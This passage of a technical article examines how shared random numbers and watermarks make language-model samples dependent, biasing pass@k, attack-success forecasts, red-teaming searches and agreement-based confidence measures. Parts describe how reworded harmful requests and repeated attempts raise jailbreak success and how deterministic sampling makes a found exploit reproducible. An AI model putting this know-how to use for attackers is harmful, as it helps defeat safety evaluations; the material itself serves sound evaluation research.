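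The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, because choosing the highest favors estimates that chance has raised. But the researchers also checked 100 of the requests by drawing 100 ordinary samples for the original and for the worst rewording. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
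| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

New random numbers can't explain this difference, because every sample had new random numbers whether or not the wording had changed. The difference also limits what any number of repetitions can establish. If an evaluator had sent the original xenophobia request 10,000 times, with independent samples and a perfect judge, the chance of seeing a failure would have been only about 0.13%. The evaluator would have been right that the model almost never fails on that prompt, but a user who phrased the request differently could have got a harmful response more than a quarter of the time.

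An evaluator needs several independent samples of each wording to tell the two effects apart. Suppose a context-seeded system receives 25 wordings and fails on three. Every wording may have a 12% failure rate, or three may always fail while the rest never do. Sending the same 25 prompts again under the same key produces the same three failures in either case. With fresh random numbers, other wordings would fail in the first case, while the same three would fail again in the second.

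Angell and colleagues point out that automated red-teaming often searches through many prompts and draws only one response to each. If the model uses fresh sampling, such a search can draw one refusal and discard a prompt that elicits unsafe responses 30% of the time. Under context-seeded sampling, repeating the prompt would not correct the mistake because it would return the same refusal.

### Failures that anyone can reproduce

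When the software computes all the random numbers from the prompt, a failing prompt fails for everyone who sends it. Joshi and colleagues raise this as an objection to deterministic inference, since an exploit becomes reliable as soon as somebody finds it. With fresh sampling, someone who learns of a prompt that fails once in 10,000 responses would still need 10,000 attempts on average to see it fail.

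The developer can reproduce such a failure just as easily, but will find it harder to check whether a fix worked. Suppose the prompt's failure rate is 1% and the developer responds to a report by adding a sentence to the system prompt. If the software hashes the whole prompt, the new sentence changes all the random numbers, so there is a 99% chance that the model will now refuse the reported request, even if the sentence does not lower the failure rate. Replacing the watermark key would appear to fix the problem in the same way.

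A better check is to turn context-seeding off and compare failure rates under the old and new system prompts. If the model fails 1% of the time with the old prompt, a thousand fresh samples should contain about ten failures. If a thousand samples with the new prompt contain none, the sentence has probably helped.

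## Estimating pass@k from samples that are not independent

Reusing random numbers leaves the average failure rate unbiased, but it biases estimates of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds. Duplicate samples lower the estimate, which makes the model look less capable if success means working code, and less dangerous if success means a harmful response.

### The standard estimator

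The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to draw ten samples, note whether any succeeded, and repeat this many times. Chen and colleagues' estimator makes better use of the same samples. The evaluator draws n samples, where n is at least k, and counts c successes. The estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of k samples that contain a success. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(n, k) sets, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

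1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With five samples, one success and k = 2, there are ten pairs, six of which contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.4.

The derivation uses independence only once, to calculate the probability that all k samples in a given set fail. If the samples are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this probability is (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over many overlapping sets, but its expected value is still exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the sets overlap. If the samples are dependent, the estimator's expected value is the probability that a randomly chosen set of k samples contains a success, which can differ from 1 − (1 − p)^k.

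Different prompts don't need to be independent of one another. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools for coding agents, points this out for a variant of pass@k that takes one run from each of k different agents. Its proof multiplies the agents' failure rates, so the agents must be independent, but within one agent's batch it assumes only that every run has the same distribution. Duplicate runs within a batch would therefore not bias this variant, but giving all the agents the same seeds could.

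Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, even when the samples are independent, because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and two evaluators observe 0.05 and 0.15. Their rates average 0.1, but the chances of ten failures that they calculate are 0.599 and 0.197, which average 0.398 instead of the correct 0.349. For a true pass@10 of 0.651, the estimate averages about 0.63 with 100 samples and 0.49 with ten.

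Milletarì and Kundu explain the same kind of bias in a related measure by noting that the shortcut amounts to drawing k times from the recorded samples with replacement. This can repeat a record that appears only once in the data, and the repeat adds no new chance of success.

### Hidden copies

Suppose a model succeeds on a prompt with probability 0.1, and an evaluator has 100 recorded samples. If the samples came from ten jobs that each restarted from the same seed and drew ten responses, they could be ten distinct responses, each appearing ten times. The evaluator doesn't know this and applies the standard estimator with n = 100.

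| Distinct responses | Copies of each | Average estimate of pass@1 | Average estimate of pass@10 | Chance of recording no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.003% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 12% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 35% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |

With ten distinct responses, a random set of ten records contains only 6.7 different ones on average, so the pass@10 estimate reflects fewer than seven independent attempts. If there is only one distinct response, every set contains ten copies of it, and the pass@10 estimate is the same as the pass@1 estimate.

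With fresh random numbers, someone whose attempts each succeed one time in ten would succeed within ten tries about two times in three. A reader of the last row could wrongly conclude that trying again doesn't help a model find a way into a computer network, or that persistence doesn't help an attacker whose harmful request was refused. The low figure would be right, on average over keys, only for users whose own software also returned copies.

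The error bars don't reveal the problem. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the estimator for independent samples, and note that estimating this variance from the observed rate gives a standard error of zero when all the samples succeed or all fail. If the samples are 100 copies of one response, they always all succeed or all fail, so the estimated standard error is always zero.

Copies have the opposite effect on pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which evaluators use to judge an agent's reliability. If a model answers a question about drug doses correctly 90% of the time, ten independent answers are all correct 35% of the time. An evaluator with 100 copies of one answer would estimate that probability at 90% on average, making the model look far more consistent than it is.

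An evaluator who knows which records are copies can keep one of each and apply the estimator to those. With ten distinct responses, this gives an unbiased estimate of pass@10, but the estimate is very noisy because it can only be 0 or 1. With one distinct response, there is no unbiased estimate of pass@k for any k above 1.

Counting unit tests as samples can also inflate pass@k. According to *Beyond Pass@k*, some benchmarks for coding agents set n to the number of unit tests run on a single program and c to the number that pass. A program that passes four of its ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1.000, although neither program works. In simulated data, the average score was 0.966 when computed this way and 0.042 when computed from separate runs. The test results are dependent, but the larger error is counting a passed test as a solved task.

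### Samples made to spread out

Dependence between samples can also raise pass@k. QuasiMoTTo, the sampler from Li and colleagues, raises it by spreading its random numbers evenly, without changing the distribution of any single response.

The method must first generate a whole response from one uniform number instead of one per token. In the earlier three-token example, 0.72 falls in the stretch for "Sorry", which runs from 0.6 to 0.9. It lies 40% of the way along that stretch, so the software uses 0.40 to choose the next token, and repeats this step for each later token. Every possible response then occupies its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability.

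To draw k responses, the software places k points at 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on, then shifts them all right by the same random amount, wrapping any point that passes 1 back around to 0. The result is called a shifted lattice. Each point is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, but the position of any one point determines the positions of all the others.

Suppose a puzzle has one correct answer, which the model gives with probability 1/8. That answer occupies an interval of length 1/8, so exactly one of eight evenly spaced points falls in it, and pass@8 is 1. With eight independent samples, pass@8 is 0.656. The lattice reaches the upper bound given earlier, the lower of kp and 1, for samples that each have the right distribution.

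The result depends on where the successes lie. If they occupied eight pieces of length 1/64, spaced 1/8 apart, the eight points would either all succeed or all fail. Pass@8 would then be 1/8, the same as with eight copies.

Li and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, sudoku and a simple pattern-completion task. It matched the accuracy of independent sampling with 25 to 47% fewer samples, and often came close to the ceiling. But the tasks suited the method. A sudoku normally has one solution, so its successes form a single stretch of the line. A harmful request can have many harmful answers, worded differently and scattered along the line, so the gain may well be smaller. The models were also small, with about one or two billion parameters, and their longest answers were 280 tokens. An attacker would also need to control the random numbers, which most online services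 don't allow.

### Repairing the estimator for a lattice

The standard estimator gives the wrong answer for lattice samples. Suppose an evaluator draws 16 lattice samples for the same puzzle to estimate pass@8. The points are 1/16 apart, so exactly two always succeed, and the estimator gives 1 − C(14, 8)/C(16, 8) = 0.767. The correct value is 1.000 for an eight-point lattice and 0.656 for independent sampling. The estimate matches neither because eight points picked at random from a lattice of 16 are neither evenly spaced nor independent.

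Li and colleagues' fix, the dyadic bootstrap, picks evenly spaced points instead. Taking every second response from the 16 gives two groups of eight. If Δ is the random shift, the even-numbered points lie at Δ, Δ + 1/8, Δ + 2/8 and so on, which is a shifted lattice of eight. The odd-numbered points lie at the same positions plus 1/16. Adding a constant to a uniform random shift, and wrapping around at 1, gives another uniform random shift, so the odd group also has the distribution of a fresh lattice. The evaluator checks whether each group contains a success and averages the results. In the puzzle, the two successes are neighbours on the line, so each group contains one and the estimate is correctly 1.

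The same argument applies to every fourth or eighth response ("dyadic" refers to these powers of two). The two groups are not independent, but as with the standard estimator, the average doesn't require them to be. The evaluator must record which point produced which response.

The repaired estimate applies to people who use the lattice sampler. A safety report that gave it as the attack success rate at eight attempts would overstate what users could achieve by resending a request. For users who resend requests, the shortcut formula works here because the 16 lattice samples always contain exactly two successes. The observed rate is therefore always 1/8, and 1 − (7/8)^8 gives the right answer of 0.656. The shortcut's bias comes from variation in the observed rate, which the lattice removes in this example.

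### Differences between prompts

A low average pass@k can also come from differences between prompts, even when every sample is independent. If half the prompts succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do, the average success rate is 10%, but the average pass@10 is 0.446, not the 0.651 it would be if every prompt succeeded 10% of the time. The lower figure is correct, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k for each prompt and then average the results.

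In pooled data, differences between prompts look like dependence between samples. If one response to a randomly chosen prompt succeeds, the prompt must be one that can succeed, so the next response is more likely to succeed. Milletarì and Kundu show that the covariance between two such responses equals the variance of the success rate across prompts, even though the responses are independent given the prompt.

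These differences also change how success grows with k. On one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. But Brown and colleagues found that the average of this chance across mathematics problems shrinks much more slowly, roughly following a power law, k^(−b), where b is a constant. Hughes and colleagues found the same for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share of prompts on which every attempt fails.

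Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to prompts with very low success rates. After k attempts, nearly all prompts with success rates well above 1/k have succeeded and most with rates well below 1/k have not, so the remaining failures are mostly on prompts with rates below about 1/k. If the share of prompts with a rate below x shrinks like x^b as x approaches zero, the remaining failures shrink like k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions.

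In the simplest case, prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average chance that k attempts all fail is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every prompt had a success rate of one half, that chance would be 0.2% after nine attempts and about 10^(−30) after 99.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation against an exception, Llama 3 8B, on which attack success rose faster than any power law. Every prompt tested succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise in the average.

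### Extrapolating attack success

The standard estimator requires k to be no larger than n, the number of samples per prompt, but an attacker can make far more attempts than an evaluator can. Some researchers therefore fit a distribution of success rates across prompts and use it to predict pass@k for larger k. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks, using a method called SABER.

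SABER assumes that success rates across prompts follow a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When α is small, many prompts have success rates near zero. The method also assumes that attempts on the same prompt are independent, so the number of successes in n attempts follows a Beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. For a large number of attempts, N, the predicted share of prompts for which every attempt fails is proportional to N^(−α).

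The version that Feng and colleagues prefer starts from the attack success rate they measured at n attempts, written ASR@n:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If an attack succeeds on 60% of prompts within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. SABER's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut formula applied to each request. In one test, an attack randomly altered the letters in requests to GPT-4.1-mini. The true rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the shortcut predicted 77.2%.

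The shortcut does badly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that will never succeed. If a request has a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, there is an 82% chance that all 100 attempts fail, but an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds.

### Criticism of extrapolation

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already recommended the Beta-binomial fit, mainly because earlier methods had faults. One common method fits a straight line to estimates of pass@k on logarithmic scales. Those estimates come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line can also predict success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues had instead sorted the observed success rates into bins and fitted a distribution to the binned rates. Kazdan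 and colleagues found that this gave too much weight to hard prompts and so underestimated pass@k.

A more basic objection, which also applies to the Beta-binomial fit, is that n samples per prompt do not generally determine pass@k for k above n, even with an unlimited number of prompts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves this result. For example, suppose an evaluator draws one response to each prompt, and half the responses succeed. If every prompt has a success rate of one half, pass@2 is 0.75. If half the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, pass@2 is 0.50. Adding more prompts can't distinguish between these two cases.

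They measured how much this matters with data from Brown and colleagues, who drew 10,000 samples per problem. For Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, about 3.1% of problems should remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The success counts from 16 samples per problem would be compatible with any value from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 samples, the range narrows to between 3.1% and 3.2%. These ranges assume the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly, so a real test with 128 problems would leave more uncertainty.

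Fitting a Beta distribution gives one estimate from the range, and that estimate can be poor. On school mathematics problems, the same model solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than 20% of the time. No smooth Beta curve can represent a single outlier like this. The fit predicted that, on average, 0.001% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 samples each, but the best estimate was 0.2%. For three other combinations of model and test, the fit predicted somewhat too many failures.

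Singh and Singh don't reject such forecasts, but argue that they should be judged by how well they predict new data. By that standard, SABER has decent support for extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000 on similar attacks. Extrapolating from 100 to a million would depend almost entirely on the Beta curve having the right shape near zero, where the evaluator has no observations. Kazdan and colleagues caution that their tests stop at 10,000 samples per problem, several orders of magnitude below what frontier developers need to predict.

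### How copies corrupt the fitted distribution

Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt is an independent draw with a fixed success rate, as does SABER. If the attempts are dependent, that dependence will appear in the fit as a difference between prompts.

Suppose every prompt in a test has a success rate of 10%, and the evaluator records 100 attempts on each. If the attempts are independent, nearly all the counts fall between 4 and 16, and the fit correctly shows that the prompts are alike. If the records are ten distinct responses, each recorded ten times, the counts can only be multiples of 10, and about 35% of prompts have no successes. The counts then have ten times the variance of counts from independent attempts. Fitting a Beta distribution of success rates to their mean and variance gives α = 1 and β = 9, which predicts that a fraction 9/(9 + N) of prompts will have no successes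 in N attempts.

| Distinct responses per prompt | Predicted to resist 100 attempts | Predicted to resist 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

The copying alone produces the power law in the middle row, which has an exponent of 1. SABER chooses α and β by maximum likelihood, which would give somewhat different numbers but the same kind of error. Its preferred version would also start from a measured success rate of about 65% at 100 attempts, when the rate should be almost 100%.

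If all 100 samples for each prompt are identical, each prompt succeeds either 0 or 100 times. The fitted α and β then approach zero, which describes a set of prompts that always or never succeed. This matches the data perfectly, so a goodness-of-fit test would not detect a problem.

Lattice samples would cause the opposite error. If each prompt's successes formed a single stretch, 100 lattice samples from a prompt with a 10% success rate would contain exactly ten successes every time. Across prompts with different success rates, the counts would vary less than they would with independent samples. A fit that assumes independent samples would therefore underestimate the differences between prompts and could predict too rapid a rise in attack success.

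Using the same 100 different seeds for every prompt is less harmful. The attempts on each prompt are still independent, so the average pass@k is unbiased. But a lucky set of seeds could raise the counts on many prompts at once, and Feng and colleagues' confidence intervals, which shrink as the number of prompts grows, would then be too narrow.

The counts alone can't show whether the prompts differ or the software copied its responses. Repeating the test with new random seeds would distinguish these explanations, as with the reworded requests earlier.

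## Agreement between samples as a sign of confidence

When a model gives the same answer ten times, the agreement suggests that the model is fairly confident in it. Evaluators use the level of agreement between samples to find answers that a model has made up. Agreement is not evidence of confidence when the samples share their random numbers, because they are then copies of one response and match however uncertain the model is.

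### Three ways to measure agreement

In self-consistency, the evaluator samples several chains of reasoning for one question and takes the most common final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues drew 40 independent samples per question. With PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, self-consistency raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The greedy answer was 40 miles, but two sampled chains both gave the correct answer, 25.

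Their explanation is that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. They also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the samples agreed with the majority, and suggested treating low agreement as a warning. The model's own probabilities were less useful because it assigned similar probabilities to its various solutions. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text therefore gave an accuracy of 74.1%, no better than a plain vote.

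A vote requires short answers that a program can compare. Manakul and colleagues' SelfCheckGPT uses agreement between samples to check longer text. It takes one response, samples several more for the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the first response against the others. It treats a sentence as probably true if the other samples support it and as probably made up if they contradict it.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulations, groups the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If q is the share of samples in a group, the entropy is the sum of −q log q over all groups. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, a six-to-four split gives 0.67, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

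### What the argument assumes

All three methods infer from agreement between samples that the model gives most of its probability to one answer, and that this answer is more likely to be right. The second inference has exceptions even when the samples are independent, since a model that has learned a common misconception will keep repeating it. Shared random numbers undermine the first inference, because they can make samples agree even when the model spreads its probability over several answers.

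Suppose a model answers each question in one half of a test correctly 95% of the time. On each question in the other half, it is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer. The evaluator draws ten samples per question and trusts the answer when all ten agree.

| Samples | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 99.8% |
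| Ten copies of one response | 100% | 72.5% |

When samples are independent, a model that is guessing will very rarely give the same answer ten times, so nearly every unanimous answer is one the model did not guess. If the samples are copies of one another, they agree even when the model is guessing, and the evaluator trusts those guesses as much as the answers that were not guessed.

Wang and colleagues found that how accurate the vote is also depends on varied reasoning. They compared sampling with beam search, which looks for several high-probability responses and tends to find similar ones. With ten responses per question, UL2-20B, a smaller Google model, got 25.3% of a set of algebra problems right by voting over samples and 21.2% by voting over beam search results.

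### Ten answers from a watermarked model

*SOLO* (Guo et al., November 2026) measured how a watermark affects both the vote and the vote's value as a sign of confidence. The study used the Gumbel-max watermark from vLLM 0.30, which runs only if the operator enables it.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, answered 600 trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark and 600 GSM8K problems. Each request asked for ten responses at a temperature of 1, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three keys. They tried several answer formats, including one in JSON, a structured text format, with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer.

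They tested the vote share (the share of samples that give the majority answer) as a measure of confidence by calculating its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the vote share is higher on a randomly chosen question that the majority got right than on a randomly chosen question that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure of confidence scores 100% and a useless one scores 50%.

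Each cell gives the result without the watermark and then with it.

| Task and format | Requests with ten identical responses | Majority answers that are right | AUROC of the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | 36% → 99.9% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| Trivia, step by step | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
| Trivia, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 85% → 50% |
| Mathematics, step by step | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
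| Mathematics, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

The AUROC in the first row is 50% because the responses are copies. If all ten responses are identical, the vote share is 100% whether the answer is right or wrong, so nearly every comparison is a tie, and ties count as half. Accuracy falls because a vote among ten copies is no better than a single response.

The same model gave varied answers without the watermark, so a repetitive model can't explain these results. The contrast was even clearer for Ministral-3-8B, another small model. It gave ten identical short answers to 5% of the trivia questions without the watermark and to 99.6% with it, and the AUROC fell from 87% to 50%.

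### Different reasoning, same answer

In the mathematics rows, most requests still produced different responses, but the vote share became less informative because of the template funnel described earlier. One response may solve the cycling problem by subtraction and another by adding up the stages of the trip, but if both use the same phrase just before the answer, they get the same random numbers for the answer.

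Those random numbers affect the answer only if more than one answer still has a substantial probability. If the reasoning has already arrived at 25, the model will write "25" with a probability close to 1, and almost no random numbers would change that. This may be why the watermark damaged the mathematics results less than the trivia results. But the answer often appears earlier, in the reasoning, after another phrase that the responses share, and the random numbers may have determined it there.

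Changes to the prompt or to the start of the response can't remove a funnel that comes later. Guo and colleagues tested two such changes, adding random text to each prompt and switching to vLLM's "all" mode, which also uses ordinary random numbers when the context overlaps the prompt, as it does at the start of a response. They also tested the two-key method from Sander and colleagues, which chooses randomly between two secret keys for each token. The table gives the AUROC of the vote share for Qwen2.5-7B.

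| Task and format | No watermark | Default watermark | "All" mode | Random text in the prompt | Two keys, second used 10% of the time | Two keys, used equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | 83% | 50% | 83% | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| Trivia, step by step | 87% | 52% | 78% | 68% | 76% | 81% |
| Trivia, JSON | 85% | 50% | 52% | 69% | 78% | 82% |
| Mathematics, step by step | 89% | 82% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 89% |
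| Mathematics, JSON | 91% | 76% | 85% | 84% | 91% | 91% |

The "all" mode solved the problem for short trivia answers, which may end before the watermark starts. It did almost nothing for trivia in JSON, where 91% of requests still returned ten identical responses. A JSON response starts with the same punctuation and field name every time, so new random numbers for those tokens probably can't make the responses differ.

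Under the two-key method, the vote share carries only a little information. If the answer is a single token and all ten responses reach it through the same context, they can contain at most two different answers, one for each key, so the evaluator learns only whether two draws agree.

### How much agreement the shared numbers add

Guo and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that two responses give the same answer. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives answer a the probability p(a), whatever the earlier reasoning. Two independent responses both give answer a with probability p(a)², so they agree with probability

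S = the sum of p(a)² over all answers

Now let ρ (rho) be the probability that both responses reach the answer through the same context, with that context appearing for the first time in each. Let κ (kappa) be the probability that two responses in this position use the same random numbers. They therefore share random numbers with probability ρκ, and in that case they always agree. Otherwise they are independent and agree with probability S. The total is

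ρκ × 1 + (1 − ρκ) × S = S + ρκ(1 − S)

If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, S = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With a single key, two responses always agree. With vLLM's default two-key setting, κ is 0.82. If every response reaches the answer through the same phrase, ρ is 1 and the probability of agreement is 0.52 + 0.82 × 0.48, or about 0.91. An evaluator who assumed independence would expect that much agreement from a model that gives its preferred answer 95% of the time.

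The same quantity determines how much the samples reveal about the model's probabilities. The proof shows that the votes of any two responses for a particular answer have a correlation of ρκ. For K responses, the variance of that answer's vote share is therefore

[p(1 − p)/K] × [1 + (K − 1)ρκ]

The second factor is the design effect, and dividing K by it gives the effective sample size. The table assumes ten responses, a 60/40 split and ρ = 1.

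| Random numbers | κ | Chance that two answers agree | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.52 | 1 | 10 |
| One of 16 keys, chosen at random for each response | 0.06 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Two keys, used equally | 0.5 | 0.76 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Two keys, second used 10% of the time | 0.82 | 0.91 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| One key | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The preferred answer still gets 60% of the votes on average in every row, because each response has the right distribution. The error arises because confidence measures use the size of the majority, whichever answer wins. The majority's share averages about 65% with ten independent samples and is always 100% with one key.

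Guo and colleagues checked the formula on a toy model that wrote twelve random tokens, then a fixed six-token phrase, then one of three answers. They measured agreement inflation, the increase in agreement as a share of the largest possible increase, which should equal ρκ. With the two-key method, inflation was 82.4% at vLLM's default setting and 50.9% with the keys used equally, close to the predicted 82% and 50%.

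The researchers also varied the length of the fixed phrase before the answer in real trivia responses from Qwen2.5-7B, using a watermark that computed its random numbers from the last eight tokens. Agreement inflation was 9% with a one-token phrase, and 19% and 15% with phrases long enough to fill the eight-token context. This fits the explanation that a shared phrase restores the same context. A longer context reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since responses sometimes share eight tokens in a row even without a long fixed phrase.

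### Results on five models

The main experiment covered five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and added competition mathematics to the trivia and school problems. This gave 26 combinations of model, task and format. The researchers used their own sampler instead of vLLM's so that they could compare different watermarks under the same conditions. The table gives averages for the trivia questions, relative to sampling without a watermark.

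| Method | Agreement inflation | Change in majority accuracy | Change in the AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 85% | −6.1 points | −27.8 points |
| SynthID-Text | 44% | −3.7 points | −9.2 points |
| A separate key for each response | 0% | −0.7 points | 0.0 points |

Without a watermark, voting over ten responses instead of drawing one raised trivia accuracy by an average of 5.5 points. The single-key watermark therefore removed roughly all the benefit of voting. It also lowered the share of requests with at least one right answer by up to 21.9 points, which shows on real data that dependence between samples reduces pass@k.

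SynthID-Text, which chooses among randomly drawn candidates, had a weaker effect. On trivia, the AUROC of its vote share fell by 4.5 to 14.9 points, depending on the model and format. On school mathematics, the change in AUROC was less consistent, ranging from −7.4 to +3.0 points, while majority accuracy fell by 0.8 to 4.4 points. The researchers used their own version of SynthID-Text, so these figures don't directly measure the watermark in Gemini.

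The semantic entropy results add little independent evidence. Guo and colleagues grouped only the short final answers, so semantic entropy differs from a vote count only where two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But the results do show that comparing meanings instead of words doesn't help. An evaluation that flags answers with high semantic entropy would flag few of this model's confabulations, and could make it seem that the model rarely makes things up.

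They did not test SelfCheckGPT, but it presumably has the same weakness, because invented facts often follow stock phrases. Suppose a model is unsure when somebody was born, and several sampled biographies contain the words "He was born in". If the phrase fills the watermark's context and has not appeared earlier in each biography, the sampler will tend to pick the same year every time. SelfCheckGPT would then count the other samples as support for the invented year.

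The smaller differences in the study are less certain than its confidence intervals suggest. The intervals for agreement and AUROC account for the choice of questions but not the choice of keys, and each result rests on only three runs with different keys. In theory, separate keys make the responses to a request independent, so their agreement inflation should be close to zero. But for one model on school mathematics in JSON, the researchers measured −17%, with an interval from −24% to −11%. Some keys probably happened to favour particular answers on many questions at once. This effect can't explain the falls of 20 or 30 points in AUROC under a single key, which are much too large and consistent.

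The study tested models of up to 14 billion parameters at temperature 1, with at most ten responses per request, and included no safety benchmark. We therefore don't know how much a watermark would affect repeated judgements about harmful content. But a grader that writes some reasoning and then ends with a fixed phrase and a verdict produces responses with the same structure as those in the study, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that ten matching verdicts are ten independent judgements.

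### Keeping the samples independent

A company can watermark several responses to one prompt and still keep them independent, but it will then detect fewer of them.

One way is to use a separate key for each response, which makes κ zero. The detector then has to try every key, so it needs a stricter threshold. With one key, a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for unwatermarked text wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked text. With ten keys, the threshold has to rise to 3.09 standard deviations to keep the same overall error rate.

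Another way is to use one key and keep a shared history of every context that appears in any response to the request. The first response to reach a context uses the keyed random numbers, and the others use ordinary ones. This never reuses a keyed number, so the responses have the same joint distribution as independent samples. But responses to one question share many phrases, and later responses carry no watermark in the phrases they share with earlier ones. With four-token contexts, only 53% of the tokens the detector scored in JSON responses to school mathematics questions carried the watermark.

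Guo and colleagues' method, SOLO, also keeps a shared history but makes contexts less likely to match. Its context consists of the last two tokens and two earlier "anchor" tokens, one 3 to 12 tokens back and the other 13 to 32 back. Two responses have the same context only if all four tokens match. This design raised the watermarked share from 53% to 68%.

SOLO gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed random-looking number and chooses the token with the lowest number in each range as the anchor. Inserting a word later usually leaves that choice unchanged. A simpler design would take each anchor from a fixed distance, such as 20 tokens back, but an inserted word would then move every token after it by one place, and the detector would look up the wrong anchors for a while. In tests, one insertion or deletion destroyed the watermark on an average of 5.9 tokens with SOLO and 27.0 with fixed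 distances.

The following table gives the share of watermarked responses from Qwen2.5-7B that each detector found when it wrongly flagged 1% of unwatermarked ones. Times are relative to the single-key detector.

| Method | Independent responses? | School mathematics | School mathematics, JSON | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | No | 30.6% | 51.6% | 1 |
| Ten separate keys | Yes | 16.2% | 33.1% | 10.1 |
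| Shared history, four-token contexts | Yes | 15.6% | 28.6% | 1 |
| SOLO | Yes | 21.9% | 37.1% | 1.5 |

Whether the last two methods beat separate keys depends on how much of the watermark signal they keep. By a rough calculation, a response that just reaches the ten-key threshold of 3.09 must keep about 75% of its signal to reach the single-key threshold of 2.33. In the experiment, methods with a shared history overtook separate keys once they watermarked 60 to 65% of the tokens. The share is below 75%, probably because the unwatermarked tokens belong to predictable phrases, where a watermark has little influence and leaves little evidence.

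SOLO detected significantly more responses than separate keys in 21 of the 26 combinations, and significantly more than the four-token history in 20. Its advantage over the four-token history mostly disappeared after the researchers replaced 10% of the tokens at random. All three methods are equally good for an evaluator, because each makes the responses to one request independent, but the company has to decide how much detection it is willing to give up.

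The guarantee covers only the responses to a single request. SOLO clears its history when the request ends and reuses the same key for the next request. An evaluator who asks for ten responses in one request therefore gets ten independent samples. If the evaluator instead sends the same prompt ten times, the responses start out identical, as with the ordinary single-key watermark. Using a separate key for each response has the same limit if the company assigns the keys in order, because the first response to every request then uses the first key.

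## Bounding the rate of rare failures

A model that produces 3,000 responses without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero. Evaluators therefore report an upper bound, the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with this result. The bound depends on how many independent trials the 3,000 responses count as, which could be anywhere from one to 3,000.

The example in this section is a test of 100 prompts with 30 responses to each, all of them free of failure.

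### The bound for independent samples

If each response fails with probability p, then n independent responses are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

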